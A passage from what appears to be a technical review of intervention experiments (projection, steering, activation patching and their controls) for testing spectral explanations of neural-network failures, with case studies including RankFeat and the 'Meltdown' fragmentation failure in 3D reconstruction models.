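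Steering is a related edit that adds the same amount to every run, $h + sv$, whereas amplification scales each run's own deviation. In the example, amplification with $\alpha = 3$ leaves a component of 18 unchanged and lowers 16 to 12, while steering with $s = 4$ raises them to 22 and 20. This amplification multiplies the variance along $v$ by nine, and steering does not change it. Amplification is therefore the more direct test of whether an unusually large eigenvalue causes the failure, and steering is the more direct test if the proposed cause is a constant shift in failing runs.

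### Layer, position and strength

The effect of an edit can depend heavily on the layer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) studies how shortcut cues in physics questions affect Qwen2.5-7B. One experiment disabled attention head 11, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, in each layer from 10 to 22. The effect was 0.540 at layer 15, 1.848 at layer 16 and −0.049 at layer 17. Heads with the same number in different layers are separate parts of the network, so the experiment did not follow one direction through the layers. Even so, testing only layer 17 would have missed the large effect at layer 16.

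The layers where a classifier can predict the failure are only a rough guide to where an edit will work. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) trained linear classifiers on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to predict whether the model would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. Balanced accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, where 0.5 is chance. Information can remain readable many layers after the network has used it, so this accuracy does not identify the layer where the decision happens.

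Later layers can also undo an edit, because each adds its own output to the residual stream. If $b_j$ is the output of layer $j$ and the edit is at layer $\ell$, the component at a later layer $m$ is

$$v\cdot h_m = v\cdot h'_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{m} v\cdot b_j .$$

Projecting out $v$ sets only $v\cdot h'_\ell$ to zero. Later layers can still use the activation's other directions and, through attention, other tokens. If either contains the same information, later layers can write the component back. A failure that persists after removal at one layer may therefore still depend on the direction.

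Jalal-Kamali dealt with this by projecting the same direction out at all 80 layers, but the result then no longer concerns a single layer. A leading eigenvector at layer 40 may account for little of the variance at layer 70, so removing it everywhere tests whether the network depends on the direction at any layer, not whether layer 40's spectrum explains the failure. Repeated removal also doesn't rule out compensation through other directions or changes in scale from normalization.

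The experimenter must also choose which token positions to edit. An edit at one token can fail because attention retrieves the information from another. Editing every token avoids this problem but applies the direction at positions where nobody estimated it, and where the average $\mu$ may be very different. Jalal-Kamali, for example, estimated a direction at the last token of the prompt and then steered along it at every position.

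Researchers must also decide how much of the network to rerun. The most informative test edits an activation and reruns all later computation. Some experiments instead pass the edited activation straight to the output layer. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) did this with small models that predict which brackets may come next in a string. Singh trained a linear classifier to read the number of open brackets from the model's final activations, then took the leading right singular vector of the classifier's weights. Removing that direction reduced the share of strings predicted entirely correctly to near zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

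The experiment shows that the output layer reads this direction, but the task nearly guarantees this. A closing bracket is valid only if a matching one is open, so a linear output layer must read something closely related to the count. Singh also interprets the collapse as a sign that no other encoding compensates for the lost direction. The test can't establish this for the model's internal computation, because only the output layer could have compensated after the edit. Singh acknowledges that the internal computations were not rerun and proposes editing the middle of the network in future work.

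The last choice is the strength $s$ of the edit. In partial removal, $h - s(v\cdot h)v$, setting $s = 1$ removes the component exactly, $s = 2$ reverses its sign, and larger values push it further in the opposite direction, so results at $s = 4$ don't show the effect of a more thorough removal. It helps to report strength both in standard deviations of the component and as a share of the activation's length, because a number like "12" has no meaning without them.

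### Necessity, sufficiency and the number of dimensions

Curing a failure by removing a component is evidence that the component is necessary for the failure in those runs. If amplifying it makes passing runs fail, that is evidence that it is sufficient, given the rest of what those runs contain. Either result can occur without the other. For example, amplifying a component may produce a failure that also has other causes, and removing the component would not cure the failure when one of those is responsible.

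Rescues and new failures differ in how easily they arise by accident. Many large edits can make a network fail, so new failures are weak evidence unless they match the original in kind. If the original model miscounts repeated words, for example, the edit should cause miscounting, not just nonsense. A rescue is harder to get by accident when the output has to be correct, as in arithmetic. If the failure is something the model does too often, an edit may seem to fix it just by damaging the model so that it does less of everything.

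Neither result shows how many dimensions the mechanism uses. Suppose a model fails whenever the sum of its components along two directions exceeds 10, and both components average 2. A failing run has components of 6 and 6. Replacing either one with its mean lowers the sum to 8 and prevents the failure. A passing run has components of 4 and 4. Amplifying either one with $\alpha = 4$ raises that component to 10 and the sum to 14, so the run fails. Both tests therefore give positive results for each direction alone, even though the mechanism uses two.

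Now suppose the model fails whenever either component exceeds 5. Replacing one component with its mean leaves the other at 6, so the model still fails. A researcher who tested only one direction at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate these conclusions in *The Confidence Manifold*. They studied how language models represent whether an answer is correct, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across 11 models, a linear classifier predicted correctness from activations with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. They then ran three kinds of intervention.

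The steering experiment added the classifier's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations at layer 20 while the model generated its answers. The error rate was 0.56 without an edit, 0.61 when steering against the direction and 0.52 when steering along it, a difference of 9.1 percentage points between the two edits. Random directions changed the rate by 0.8 points, and directions perpendicular to the classifier's changed it by 0.3. Across six models, the effect of steering ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The direction therefore influences answers, though most errors remained.

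In their erasure experiment, Cho and colleagues projected out the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. A classifier's AUROC then fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. This doesn't show that it is necessary for the failure, because the experiment measured whether a classifier could still tell the answers apart, not whether the model answered differently. The result also doesn't show whether the difference between correct and incorrect answers spans one dimension or eight, since removing a single direction is in theory enough to defeat a linear classifier with two classes.

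The team estimated the number of dimensions with distributed alignment search, which learns $k$ directions such that swapping the components along them between a correct and an incorrect example flips the predicted correctness. They repeated the search for different values of $k$.

| Model | Best $k$ | AUROC at best $k$ | AUROC at $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
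| Llama-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect at the one layer they tested in each model. The conclusion is reasonable, but the differences are small. A larger subspace also has more parameters to fit to the same data, so overfitting could explain some of the decline at 32 dimensions.

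A sweep over leading eigenvectors takes directions in order of variance, rather than choosing them for their effect as distributed alignment search does. If a failure disappears only after a researcher removes the top ten eigenvectors, the cause could still be a single direction that overlaps with all ten.

Some directions fail these tests even though a classifier can easily detect them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma, Google's family of open models, that encodes whether a gain or loss has been realised. The direction generalised to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

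An edit can also have the opposite of the predicted effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a point in training where it scores below chance on a forced choice. The suspected cause was a direction that distinguishes repeated from non-repeated mentions. Subtracting that direction should have raised accuracy if it caused the errors, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 at full strength and to 0.230 at four times that strength. Control directions did not have the same effect, so the direction does influence the output, but the fall in accuracy shows that it does not cause the failure.

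These tests are still needed when a score predicts natural failures well. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used a single internal score to search for rewordings of exam questions that would make a language model fail. The rewordings it picked failed 20.02% of the time, compared with 2.49% for low-risk ones. According to the paper, however, the score does not necessarily predict what happens when an experimenter changes a direction the score leaves out.

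### Random directions and equal edit size

A random direction is the most common control, but the comparison can easily be too weak. In $d$ dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the activation's length. If an activation has length 100 and 4,096 dimensions, projecting out a random direction would typically move it by about 1.6, whereas projecting out the suspected direction in the earlier example moves it by 20.

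The remedy is to subtract a random vector of length 20. The random vector has to be as long as the edit it is compared with, so mean replacement in the same example would need one of length 2. *Steering the Language Axis* scales its random vectors to the length of its steering edit, which makes them a fair control for steering, but its mean replacement would need random vectors of a different length.

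Even when a random edit has the same length as the PC1 edit, it is usually more extreme relative to normal variation, because activations vary less along most random directions than along PC1. If the standard deviation is 2 along PC1 and 0.5 along a random direction, a change of 2 units is one standard deviation along PC1 but four along the random direction. The control is convincing if this more extreme edit leaves the failure unchanged. If it also changes the failure, the result is hard to interpret, because the random edit may have disrupted the network in a different way.

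A test needs more than one random direction as a control, because a suspected direction with no special role would still have a larger effect than a single random one half the time. With 20 random directions, it would have the largest effect with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. The spread of the controls' effects also varies between models. *Copying Before Suppression* compared a chosen set of attention heads with 200 similar sets. On one measure, the effects of these control sets ranged from −0.023 to +0.056 in the original model and from −0.007 to +0.316 in a retrained version of it. A researcher who drew only a few control sets in the retrained model could easily have missed the large effects.

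Having more effect than a random direction is easy, because most random directions do almost nothing. In *Confidence Without Cause*, disabling the suspected attention heads had about 100 times the effect of a random change of equal size, but only three to five times the effect of editing a different layer or bringing in activations from other prompts. The smaller ratios are more informative because those controls also disturb the network in ways that affect its behavior.

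Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* why a large effect can be unconvincing. They trained three types of small network, with three random seeds each, to predict the motion of simulated objects. During collisions, they suppressed a direction associated with contact, and while an object was hidden, they suppressed one associated with object permanence. The table gives the average increase in prediction error and how far it exceeded each control.

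| | Contact | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 0.00317 | 0.00711 |
| Margin over a matched random direction | +0.00182 | −0.00134 |
| Margin over a random subspace | +0.00140 | +0.00229 |
| Margin over shuffled labels | +0.00194 | +0.00589 |

Suppressing the object-permanence direction did more than twice as much damage, but suppressing a random direction did even more, so Liu and Chen claim a specific effect only for contact. Like Singh, they decoded the edited states without rerunning the later computation, so the results describe how the output layer decodes those states.

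### Other controls

A spectral diagnosis singles out the leading directions, so researchers should also edit lower-ranked eigen-directions one at a time for comparison. Mean replacement without rescaling the edit removes all the variation along each direction, so it compares directions by variance times sensitivity, the quantity from Salfati's formula. Edits of equal length compare them by sensitivity alone. If PC1 has the largest effect in the first comparison but not in the second, its influence comes from its large variance rather than from a special role in the network.

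Shuffling the labels tests the procedure that produced the direction. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "failing" and "passing", estimates a new direction and repeats the edit. Shuffling within pairs doesn't work for the uncentred difference matrix $C_{\text{diff}}$, because the shuffled matrix is identical to the original. Swapping the labels in a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, which leaves $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged. A better control uses differences between two passing runs on the same input. If editing along the leading eigenvector of those differences works equally well, the original matrix captured ordinary variation between runs rather than failure.

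Measuring the effect across a range of edit strengths, or numbers of directions, is more informative than using a single setting. If a component causes a failure, larger edits should usually have larger effects, at least until the network breaks down. But damage of any kind also tends to grow with strength, so the test should compare the whole curve for the suspected direction with the whole curve for the controls. In Liu and Chen's experiment, error rose with strength in all nine networks for both directions, including the direction that did not raise error more than a random one did.

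A sweep over 10 values of $k$, 8 strengths and 30 layers tests 2,400 combinations, and the best one will look impressive by chance even if none has a real effect. To guard against this, researchers can choose the setting on one set of runs and test it on another, or run the same search on random directions and compare the best results.

An edit should also leave unrelated abilities intact, because a model that can no longer form sentences would make no false claims and so would appear fixed. Researchers can check for this by measuring perplexity, accuracy on tasks that don't involve the failure, and results on runs that passed before the edit. This control is especially important for PC1 because Acharya and colleagues found that edits along high-variance directions can damage fluency more in some models.

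Finally, the statistics should be paired, because every input goes through both the edited and the unedited network. The informative cases are those where the outcome changed. McNemar's test compares the number of failures that became successes with the number of successes that became failures. If the edit had no systematic effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely. Few experiments include all of these controls, though Plattner and colleagues' study of 3D reconstruction has four.

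### The response-mode experiment

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama-3.3-70B combines several of these controls. The model received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It replied to 42 with a clarifying question, which the paper calls a derail, and answered or otherwise responded to the other 58. A derail is not always a failure, since a question may be the better reply, but the same design would work equally well for studying a clear failure.

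Jalal-Kamali took the average activation of the derailed items at layer 40, subtracted the average for the other items, and scaled the result to length 1. Because this direction was fitted to behaviour and was not an eigenvector, its success is not evidence for a spectral diagnosis. Jalal-Kamali estimated the direction on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so that no direction was tested on the items that produced it. The table gives the number of derails.

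| Test items | No edit | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Other half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first row, removing the fitted direction stopped 14 items from derailing and made 2 others derail. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.004. In the second row, all 18 changes went the same way (p = 0.0000076). The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical), so the result does not depend on one lucky sample.

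Removing a random direction hardly affected the number of derails, but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, so the control edit did have some effect. However, the random direction matches the fitted one in length, but not necessarily in how far removing it moves the activations. Llama's activations at layer 40 have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1, so projecting out a random direction typically moves them by about 0.13. Removing the fitted direction probably moves them further. A random edit scaled to the same size as the fitted edit would have been a stricter control.

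The removal may also have worked partly as steering, because it set the component to zero rather than to its mean. If derailed items had a mean component of 3 and answered items a mean of 1, zero would lie beyond the answered items, and projecting out would push every item away from derailing. Mean replacement would show whether deleting the differences between items is enough by itself.

The steering results support the claim that adding the direction is enough to cause derails. The share of the 50 test items that derailed rose steadily from 0% at a strength of −12 to 40% with no edit and 86% at +12. At least 23 of the 30 items that didn't derail without the edit did so at +12. General damage to the model is a poor explanation, because the replies stayed fluent and steering the opposite way reduced derails. However, an edit of 12 is about as long as the activation, which is large enough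 that it could cause some damage, and the sweep had no random direction for comparison.

Together, these results are good evidence that the direction influences whether this model asks a question. The direction does not account for all derails, since nine remained in one half and five in the other after it was removed.

### RankFeat, an early removal of the leading component

Researchers removed leading spectral components from image classifiers several years before most of the work on language models. A classifier often assigns a confident label to an image from a category absent from its training data. Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, tried to detect these unfamiliar images. They observed that the activations for an unfamiliar image tended to have a much larger leading singular value than those for a familiar one, while the other singular values were similar. They suggested that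 this leading component largely determines the overconfident labels.

For each image, RankFeat arranges the activations of a late layer in a matrix $X$, with one column per position in the image. It then subtracts the component with the largest singular value:

$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top = X - u_1u_1^\top X .$$

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as projecting $u_1$ out of the activation at every position. RankFeat computes $u_1$ separately for each image and does not centre the matrix, so $u_1$ is not the PC1 of a dataset. Because these activations are never negative, as the paper notes, $u_1$ will often lie close to the image's average activation. The classifier averages over positions before it assigns a label, so the edit may delete much of what the classifier normally uses.

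Song and colleagues found that the edit changed most of the labels for unfamiliar images but few of those for familiar ones. They inferred from this that the leading component drives the labels of unfamiliar images. But the length of the edit is $s_1$, which they also observed to be larger for unfamiliar images, and a larger edit in almost any direction would probably change more labels. Subtracting a random component of length $s_1$ would test whether the size of the edit explains the result, but the main comparisons vary the number of components and the layer, not the direction.

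The method detected unfamiliar images well in the original experiments. The team calculated a confidence score from the edited activations and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On a ResNetv2-101 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 71.03% of unfamiliar images passed the threshold without the edit. Removing the leading component at the last block of layers reduced this to 39.69%, and combining two blocks reduced it to 36.80%. The best earlier method reached 54.70%.

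Removing more components did not help. With two removed, 57.92% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar, and with three, 61.94% did. This fits the observation that only the largest singular value differs between the two kinds of image. Keeping only the leading component was also less effective than removing it by this measure, with 58.49% passing, but the AUROCs were close, at 86.30% for keeping it and 87.84% for removing it. The leading component and the remainder therefore both contain information about whether an image is familiar. These results concern only detection. The edit could not correct the classifier's output for an unfamiliar image, because none of the classifier's categories is the right label.

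*RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023) extended the idea from activations to weights by removing the leading component of a weight matrix. But the original method, RankFeat, did badly in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an independent comparison of about 40 detectors under common conditions. The table gives the AUROC for the easier kind of unfamiliar images, where 50% is guessing. The energy score is RankFeat's confidence score calculated without the edit.

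| Familiar images | Network | Energy score | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.21% | 75.87% |
| ImageNet, 200 categories | ResNet-18 | 90.86% | 38.22% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ResNet-50 | 89.47% | 53.93% |

Removing the leading component made the same score worse in all three cases. With 200 categories, the score did worse than guessing, so unfamiliar images tended to score as more familiar than familiar ones. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because Zhang and colleagues used two of the original paper's sets of unfamiliar images in their ImageNet tests. But they tested different networks, and differences in implementation may also have contributed. Song and colleagues had reported gains on three networks with very different designs, so gains on several networks did not guarantee a gain on another. *RankOOD* (2025), which proposes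 a newer detector, still lists RankFeat among the weakest methods in its comparison.

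## A complete test: spectral entropy and fragmented 3D reconstructions

Plattner and colleagues found a spectral signature of a failure, traced it to one place in a network, and then tested whether the signature or the directions behind it caused the failure. They studied WaLa and Make-a-Shape, two models that reconstruct an object's surface from a point cloud, a set of points on that surface. Both are diffusion models, which refine random noise over a series of denoising steps. In WaLa, each step runs through 32 transformer blocks. Every block has a cross-attention unit that passes information about the point cloud to the emerging shape.

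When the cloud contains few points, moving them slightly along the surface can make either model output hundreds of disconnected pieces instead of one object. The paper calls this failure Meltdown. Meltdown suits an intervention study because counting the pieces measures failure objectively, and an experimenter can move the points gradually from a cloud that works to one that doesn't.

### The failure and its cause in the input

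Most of the experiments use a sphere of radius 1. The team placed 400 points almost evenly over it, then made a less even cloud by adding random noise to each point and returning it to the surface. The parameter ρ sets how far each point moves along the surface from its first position (ρ = 0) to its second (ρ = 1). In each comparison, WaLa starts from the same random noise, so only the cloud differs. WaLa outputs one sphere at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.4, the setting for most of the tests, it outputs about 145 pieces on average over six random seeds.

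To find out which property of the cloud matters, the team generated 1,437 clouds and ran each with five seeds. They measured unevenness by

$$E = \sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2},$$

which grows as the points $p_i$ crowd together. With 400 points, WaLa never failed in 675 runs where $E$ was less than 1% above its value for the even cloud. It failed in 762 of 765 runs where $E$ was more than 20% above it. Unevenness also predicted failure with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The encoder, which converts the cloud into vectors for the cross-attention units, preserved nearly all of this information. An uneven cloud is therefore an earlier cause of the failure, and any internal measurement that responds to unevenness will correlate with Meltdown.

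The failure is easy to provoke on realistic objects too. For each object, a search found the smallest number of points that gave a connected shape, then looked for the smallest movement of those points that broke it. In WaLa, the search found such a movement for 926 of 1,030 household objects in Google Scanned Objects and 352 of 381 jet-engine brackets in SimJEB. In Make-a-Shape, it found one for all 160 objects in smaller samples from the two sets. Because the search chooses the sparsest point cloud that works, these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. On the one bracket where the team varied the density, failures were most common with few points.

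### Where the failure enters the network

The team then used activation patching to find which part of WaLa caused the failure. They recorded 19 activations in each of the 32 blocks at each of 8 denoising steps, and copied them one at a time from a healthy run into a failing one, for a total of 4,864 patches. They repeated this for three seeds.

Copying the cross-attention output restored a connected sphere at only one of the 256 combinations of block and step, namely block 4 (counting from 0) in the first denoising step. Below, $Y$ denotes the cross-attention output at that block and step. Patches to self-attention, which exchanges information within the emerging shape, never worked. Patches around the feed-forward unit worked at seven other combinations, all in the first or last block and at later steps, but they gave less regular spheres.

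In the first step, patching the whole residual stream rescued the run at any point from the input of block 4 onward, but not at the input of block 3 or earlier. Patching a single unit in blocks 5 to 31 never rescued the run at that step. By block 5, the residual stream already carried the failure, and correcting one later contribution to it was not enough.

$Y$ is a matrix with one row per token of the shape and one column per feature. As ρ increased, the spectral entropy of $Y$, computed without centring, rose smoothly, while the number of pieces jumped. Effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, so it tracked the failure equally well. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest showed no clear relation to failure.

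High entropy therefore predicted failure well at the place where an intervention worked. But the successful patch doesn't show that high entropy caused the failure, because patching $Y$ replaces its directions and everything else about it along with its entropy.

### Separating entropy from direction

To separate the two, the team edited only part of $Y$. They took the difference between the failing and healthy outputs and decomposed it:

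$$D = Y_{\text{fail}} - Y_{\text{healthy}} = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad Y_{\text{new}} = Y_{\text{fail}} - D\,V_mV_m^\top .$$

The columns of $V_m$ are the first $m$ right singular vectors of $D$. The edit replaces the failing output's values along those $m$ directions with the healthy run's values and leaves the other directions unchanged. Including every direction would be the same as patching all of $Y$, which was already known to work, so the informative result is how few directions are enough.

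| Directions corrected ($m$) | Runs rescued | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 100 | 143.6 |
| 10 | 76 of 100 | 24.0 |
| 20 | 100 of 100 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 100 of 100 | 1.0 |

The first five directions account for more of the difference than any other five, yet correcting them barely helped. Correcting 20 directions produced a sphere in every run, and its average distance from an ideal sphere matched that of the healthy reference to four decimal places.

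The team compared this edit with four controls. Scalar attenuation shrinks all of $Y_{\text{fail}}$ by one factor. The random-subspace control subtracts a matrix with the same singular values as the successful correction, but along random feature directions perpendicular to the original ones. The third adds random noise. These three edits change $Y$ by the same amount as the successful one, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes.

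The fourth control keeps the top 20 singular components of $Y_{\text{fail}}$ itself, rather than those of the difference, and discards the rest. It does not control for the size of the change, which depends on how much it discards. It is useful because dropping the smallest components always concentrates the spectrum and lowers the entropy.

| Edit at $m = 20$ | Spectral entropy afterwards | Runs rescued |
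|---|---|---|
| Correct the top 20 directions of the difference | 1.613 | 100 of 100 |
| Shrink the whole output | 1.639 | 0 of 100 |
| Subtract the same amount along random directions | 1.779 | 0 of 100 |
| Add random noise | 1.884 | 0 of 100 |
| Keep the output's own top 20 components | 1.582 | 0 of 100 |

The team also ran the controls at 5, 10 and 50 directions, with three random draws per seed for the random subspace and the noise. None of the 3,200 control runs produced a sphere.

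If high entropy caused Meltdown, lowering it far enough should prevent the failure. Keeping the top 20 components lowered entropy further than the successful edit did, yet every run still failed. The successful edit lowered entropy by only 0.026 from its value in the unedited failing output. That value was 1.639, the same as after uniform shrinking, which leaves each singular value's share of the total unchanged. The standard deviation between seeds was below 0.005 for every edit, so noise does not explain the order of the values.

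The table doesn't rule out the possibility that a run succeeds only when entropy falls in a narrow range around 1.613, because none of the controls had exactly that entropy. PowerRemap, another edit to $Y$ from the same study, makes this very unlikely, because at full strength it pushes the entropy much lower and still rescues the run. A more direct check would combine the singular values of the repaired output with the singular directions of the failing one. This would reproduce the successful run's entropy exactly without applying its correction.

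The most likely explanation is that an uneven cloud changes $Y$ along particular directions, and this change both raises the entropy and breaks up the shape. If so, high entropy can warn of fragmentation, but lowering the entropy is the wrong way to fix it.

The positive result is narrower than the negative one. The 20 directions come from the same pair of runs that the edit repairs, and the edit requires the healthy run's values. So the experiment shows that a small part of the difference between two runs determines the outcome, but it does not identify a fixed set of 20 directions that would predict or repair Meltdown for a new point cloud. The controls also cover only WaLa's reconstruction of a sphere, not the household objects or brackets.

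### Why one deletion means different things in the two models

A simpler experiment would have set $Y$ to zero, which also restores a connected shape in WaLa. The model can still build the sphere because the point cloud supplies enough information through the other 31 cross-attention outputs in each denoising step and through 32 adjustments to the network's normalisation layers. The result therefore doesn't show that $Y$ as a whole is harmful, or which part of it causes the fragmentation.

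Make-a-Shape has only 8 cross-attention outputs and lacks WaLa's parallel routes through normalisation. Its critical output is also in block 4 of the first step, but setting that output to zero makes the result worse, so the team could learn more by splitting the output into its singular components and deleting some of them.

| Edit to Make-a-Shape's output | Connected shapes out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
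| None | 25 |
| Keep the top 5 or 10 components | 99 |
| Keep the top 50 or more | No change |
| Remove the top components | 4 to 8 |

A quarter of the runs already produced connected shapes without an edit, so keeping only the top 5 or 10 components added 74 successes. Restoring components 11 to 50 brought the failures back, so the harmful part of the signal must lie largely in those components. The leading components carry information that the model needs to build the shape. Projecting them out, on the assumption that they caused the failure, would have made it more common.

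On their own, the Make-a-Shape results also fit the entropy diagnosis. Keeping only the top components lowers entropy, and it rescued most runs. Removing them probably raises entropy, and it caused more failures. The controls on WaLa separate the two explanations.

Keeping the top 5 or 10 components of $Y$ rescued almost every run in Make-a-Shape but none in WaLa. The harmful signal evidently occupies different parts of the two models' spectra, even though it enters at the same block and step.

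### The reverse test

In the experiments so far, the team tried to repair failing runs. They also tested the reverse, copying each activation from a failing run into a healthy one to see whether it caused a failure. They repeated all 4,864 patches in this direction, again with three seeds. The table compares the two directions for block 4 in the first denoising step of WaLa.

| Activation copied | Healthy value into a failing run | Failing value into a healthy run |
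|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | Rescued | No failure |
| Cross-attention output $Y$ | Rescued | No failure |
| Residual stream leaving the block | Rescued | Failure |
| Self-attention or feed-forward output | Not rescued | No failure |

Inserting the failing $Y$ into a healthy run still gave a clean sphere. Inserting a failing cross-attention output at any of the other 255 combinations of block and step didn't cause a failure either. Correcting $Y$ is therefore enough to prevent Meltdown in these runs, but a failing $Y$ alone does not cause it.

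Plattner and colleagues suggest that the seven remaining denoising steps still receive the healthy cloud, so they pull the shape back towards a sphere. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same seven steps do not prevent failure when the residual stream leaving block 4 comes from a failing run. The results fit better with a failure that requires both a residual stream already altered by earlier blocks and a failing contribution from block 4's cross-attention. If either one is healthy, the model builds a sphere. The stream leaving the block contains both, which would explain why it alone causes failure when inserted. If the team had tested only rescues, $Y$ would have looked like the complete cause.

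The paper explains the sudden jump from one piece to many with a bifurcation, a point where a process goes from having one stable outcome to having two. Early in denoising, runs that start close together stay close. Past the bifurcation, they move towards either a sphere or a fragmented shape, so a small difference beforehand can decide the result. The team plotted 1,000 runs of WaLa at ρ = 0.4 with different starting noise. The runs were still close together after the first denoising step and began to separate in the second, which fits the finding that an edit to $Y$ in the first step decides the outcome.

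However, the evidence for two outcomes at that setting is not entirely consistent. The 1,000 runs produced both spheres and fragmented shapes, but in a separate experiment at ρ = 0.4, all 24 runs with new starting noise failed, each with at least 134 pieces. The two experiments may have used different uneven clouds, since ρ measures how far the points have moved towards a random target, not how uneven they are.

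### PowerRemap

The correction along 20 directions needs a healthy run for comparison, which a user with only a failing cloud does not have. The team therefore designed PowerRemap, which needs only the failing output. It keeps the singular directions of $Y$ and changes its singular values:

$$\sigma_i' = \sigma_{\max}\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1 .$$

The largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$ stays the same and every smaller one shrinks, with the smallest shrinking by the largest factor. With $\gamma = 2$, singular values of 10, 5 and 1 become 10, 2.5 and 0.1, and the spectral entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.22. With $\gamma = 100$, almost nothing remains except the leading component, unless another singular value is nearly as large.

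PowerRemap can never raise the entropy. After the edit, each component's share of the total is proportional to $\sigma_i^{2\gamma}$, and differentiating the entropy $S$ gives

$$\frac{dS}{d\gamma} = -\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln \sigma_i^2) \le 0,$$

where the variance weights each component by its share. Entropy therefore falls steadily as $\gamma$ increases, unless all the nonzero singular values are equal.

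The team applied PowerRemap to the failures the search algorithm had found, and counted a failure as rescued if the output became a single connected piece.

| Model | Objects | Failures rescued | Strength $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaLa | Google Scanned Objects | 910 of 926 (98.3%) | 100 |
| WaLa | SimJEB | 344 of 352 (97.7%) | 100 |
| Make-a-Shape | Google Scanned Objects, sample | 110 of 130 (84.6%) | Any of ten values from 1.05 to 2 |
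| Make-a-Shape | SimJEB, sample | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | Any of ten values from 1.05 to 2 |

For Make-a-Shape, an object counts as rescued if any of the ten strengths worked. A user could also try all ten and pick one that worked, because the number of pieces is visible in the output. But ten attempts make a chance success more likely, which weakens the evidence about the mechanism. The search also stopped at the smallest movement of the points that caused failure, so these runs may be close to the boundary between success and failure, where an unrelated edit might also make them succeed. Random edits of the same size on these objects would show how often that happens.

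The team compared PowerRemap with simpler remedies on a harder case, the sphere at ρ = 0.4. PowerRemap rescued every run over six seeds. Adding noise at any of the eight denoising steps, at two strengths, rescued none of 96 runs, and trying four new starting points for each seed rescued none of 24. Spreading the points more evenly with a standard algorithm also failed, but this was a weak test of that remedy because the algorithm at best reduced $E$ from 109% to 39% above the even cloud's value, still well within the range where nearly every run fails.

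The team also checked whether PowerRemap damages healthy runs. It left one SimJEB bracket connected across ten seeds at every strength tested. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one object and didn't measure whether finer details changed.

In an earlier version of the paper, Plattner and colleagues concluded from PowerRemap's success that there was "a causal link between spectral entropy and Meltdown". The later controls contradict this. PowerRemap lowers entropy by weakening every direction except the leading one. If some of the weakened directions carry the harmful signal, the edit will repair the run, and the fall in entropy will be a side effect.

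This explanation fits Make-a-Shape well. At 1.10, the median successful strength for the household objects, a component half as large as the leading one keeps 93% of its size, and one a hundredth as large keeps 63%. PowerRemap therefore largely preserves the leading components, which the model needs, and weakens the smaller ones, where the harmful signal appears to lie.

The evidence from WaLa is less clear. At $\gamma = 100$, PowerRemap nearly deletes everything in $Y$ except its leading component, and WaLa can build the sphere with no $Y$ at all. PowerRemap's success may therefore depend largely on $Y$ being redundant. Gentler settings also worked, with high success on one bracket at strengths above 2, so complete deletion isn't necessary. But keeping the top five components rescued no runs. If PowerRemap leaves little except the first component, components two to five must contain enough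 of the harmful signal to sustain the failure.

In plots of WaLa's runs, those repaired with PowerRemap followed a different path from the unedited ones and ended in a small cluster that unedited runs reached only occasionally. PowerRemap therefore does not simply return a failing run to its healthy course.

A sweep over 512 sites supports the same conclusion. The team applied PowerRemap at $\gamma = 100$ to the cross-attention and feed-forward outputs of every block at every step, and four of the sites gave an acceptable sphere. One was $Y$, and two others were the cross-attention output of block 3 and the feed-forward output of block 0, both earlier in the same denoising step. Copying healthy values into those two sites had not rescued the run, so PowerRemap must work there by some means other than restoring healthy values.

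## Changing the spectrum as a whole, or the process that produces it

PowerRemap reshapes a whole spectrum but keeps its directions. Researchers need such edits because many spectral diagnoses concern the shape of the spectrum rather than any one direction. One common diagnosis is that a network fails because its activations have collapsed onto a few directions.

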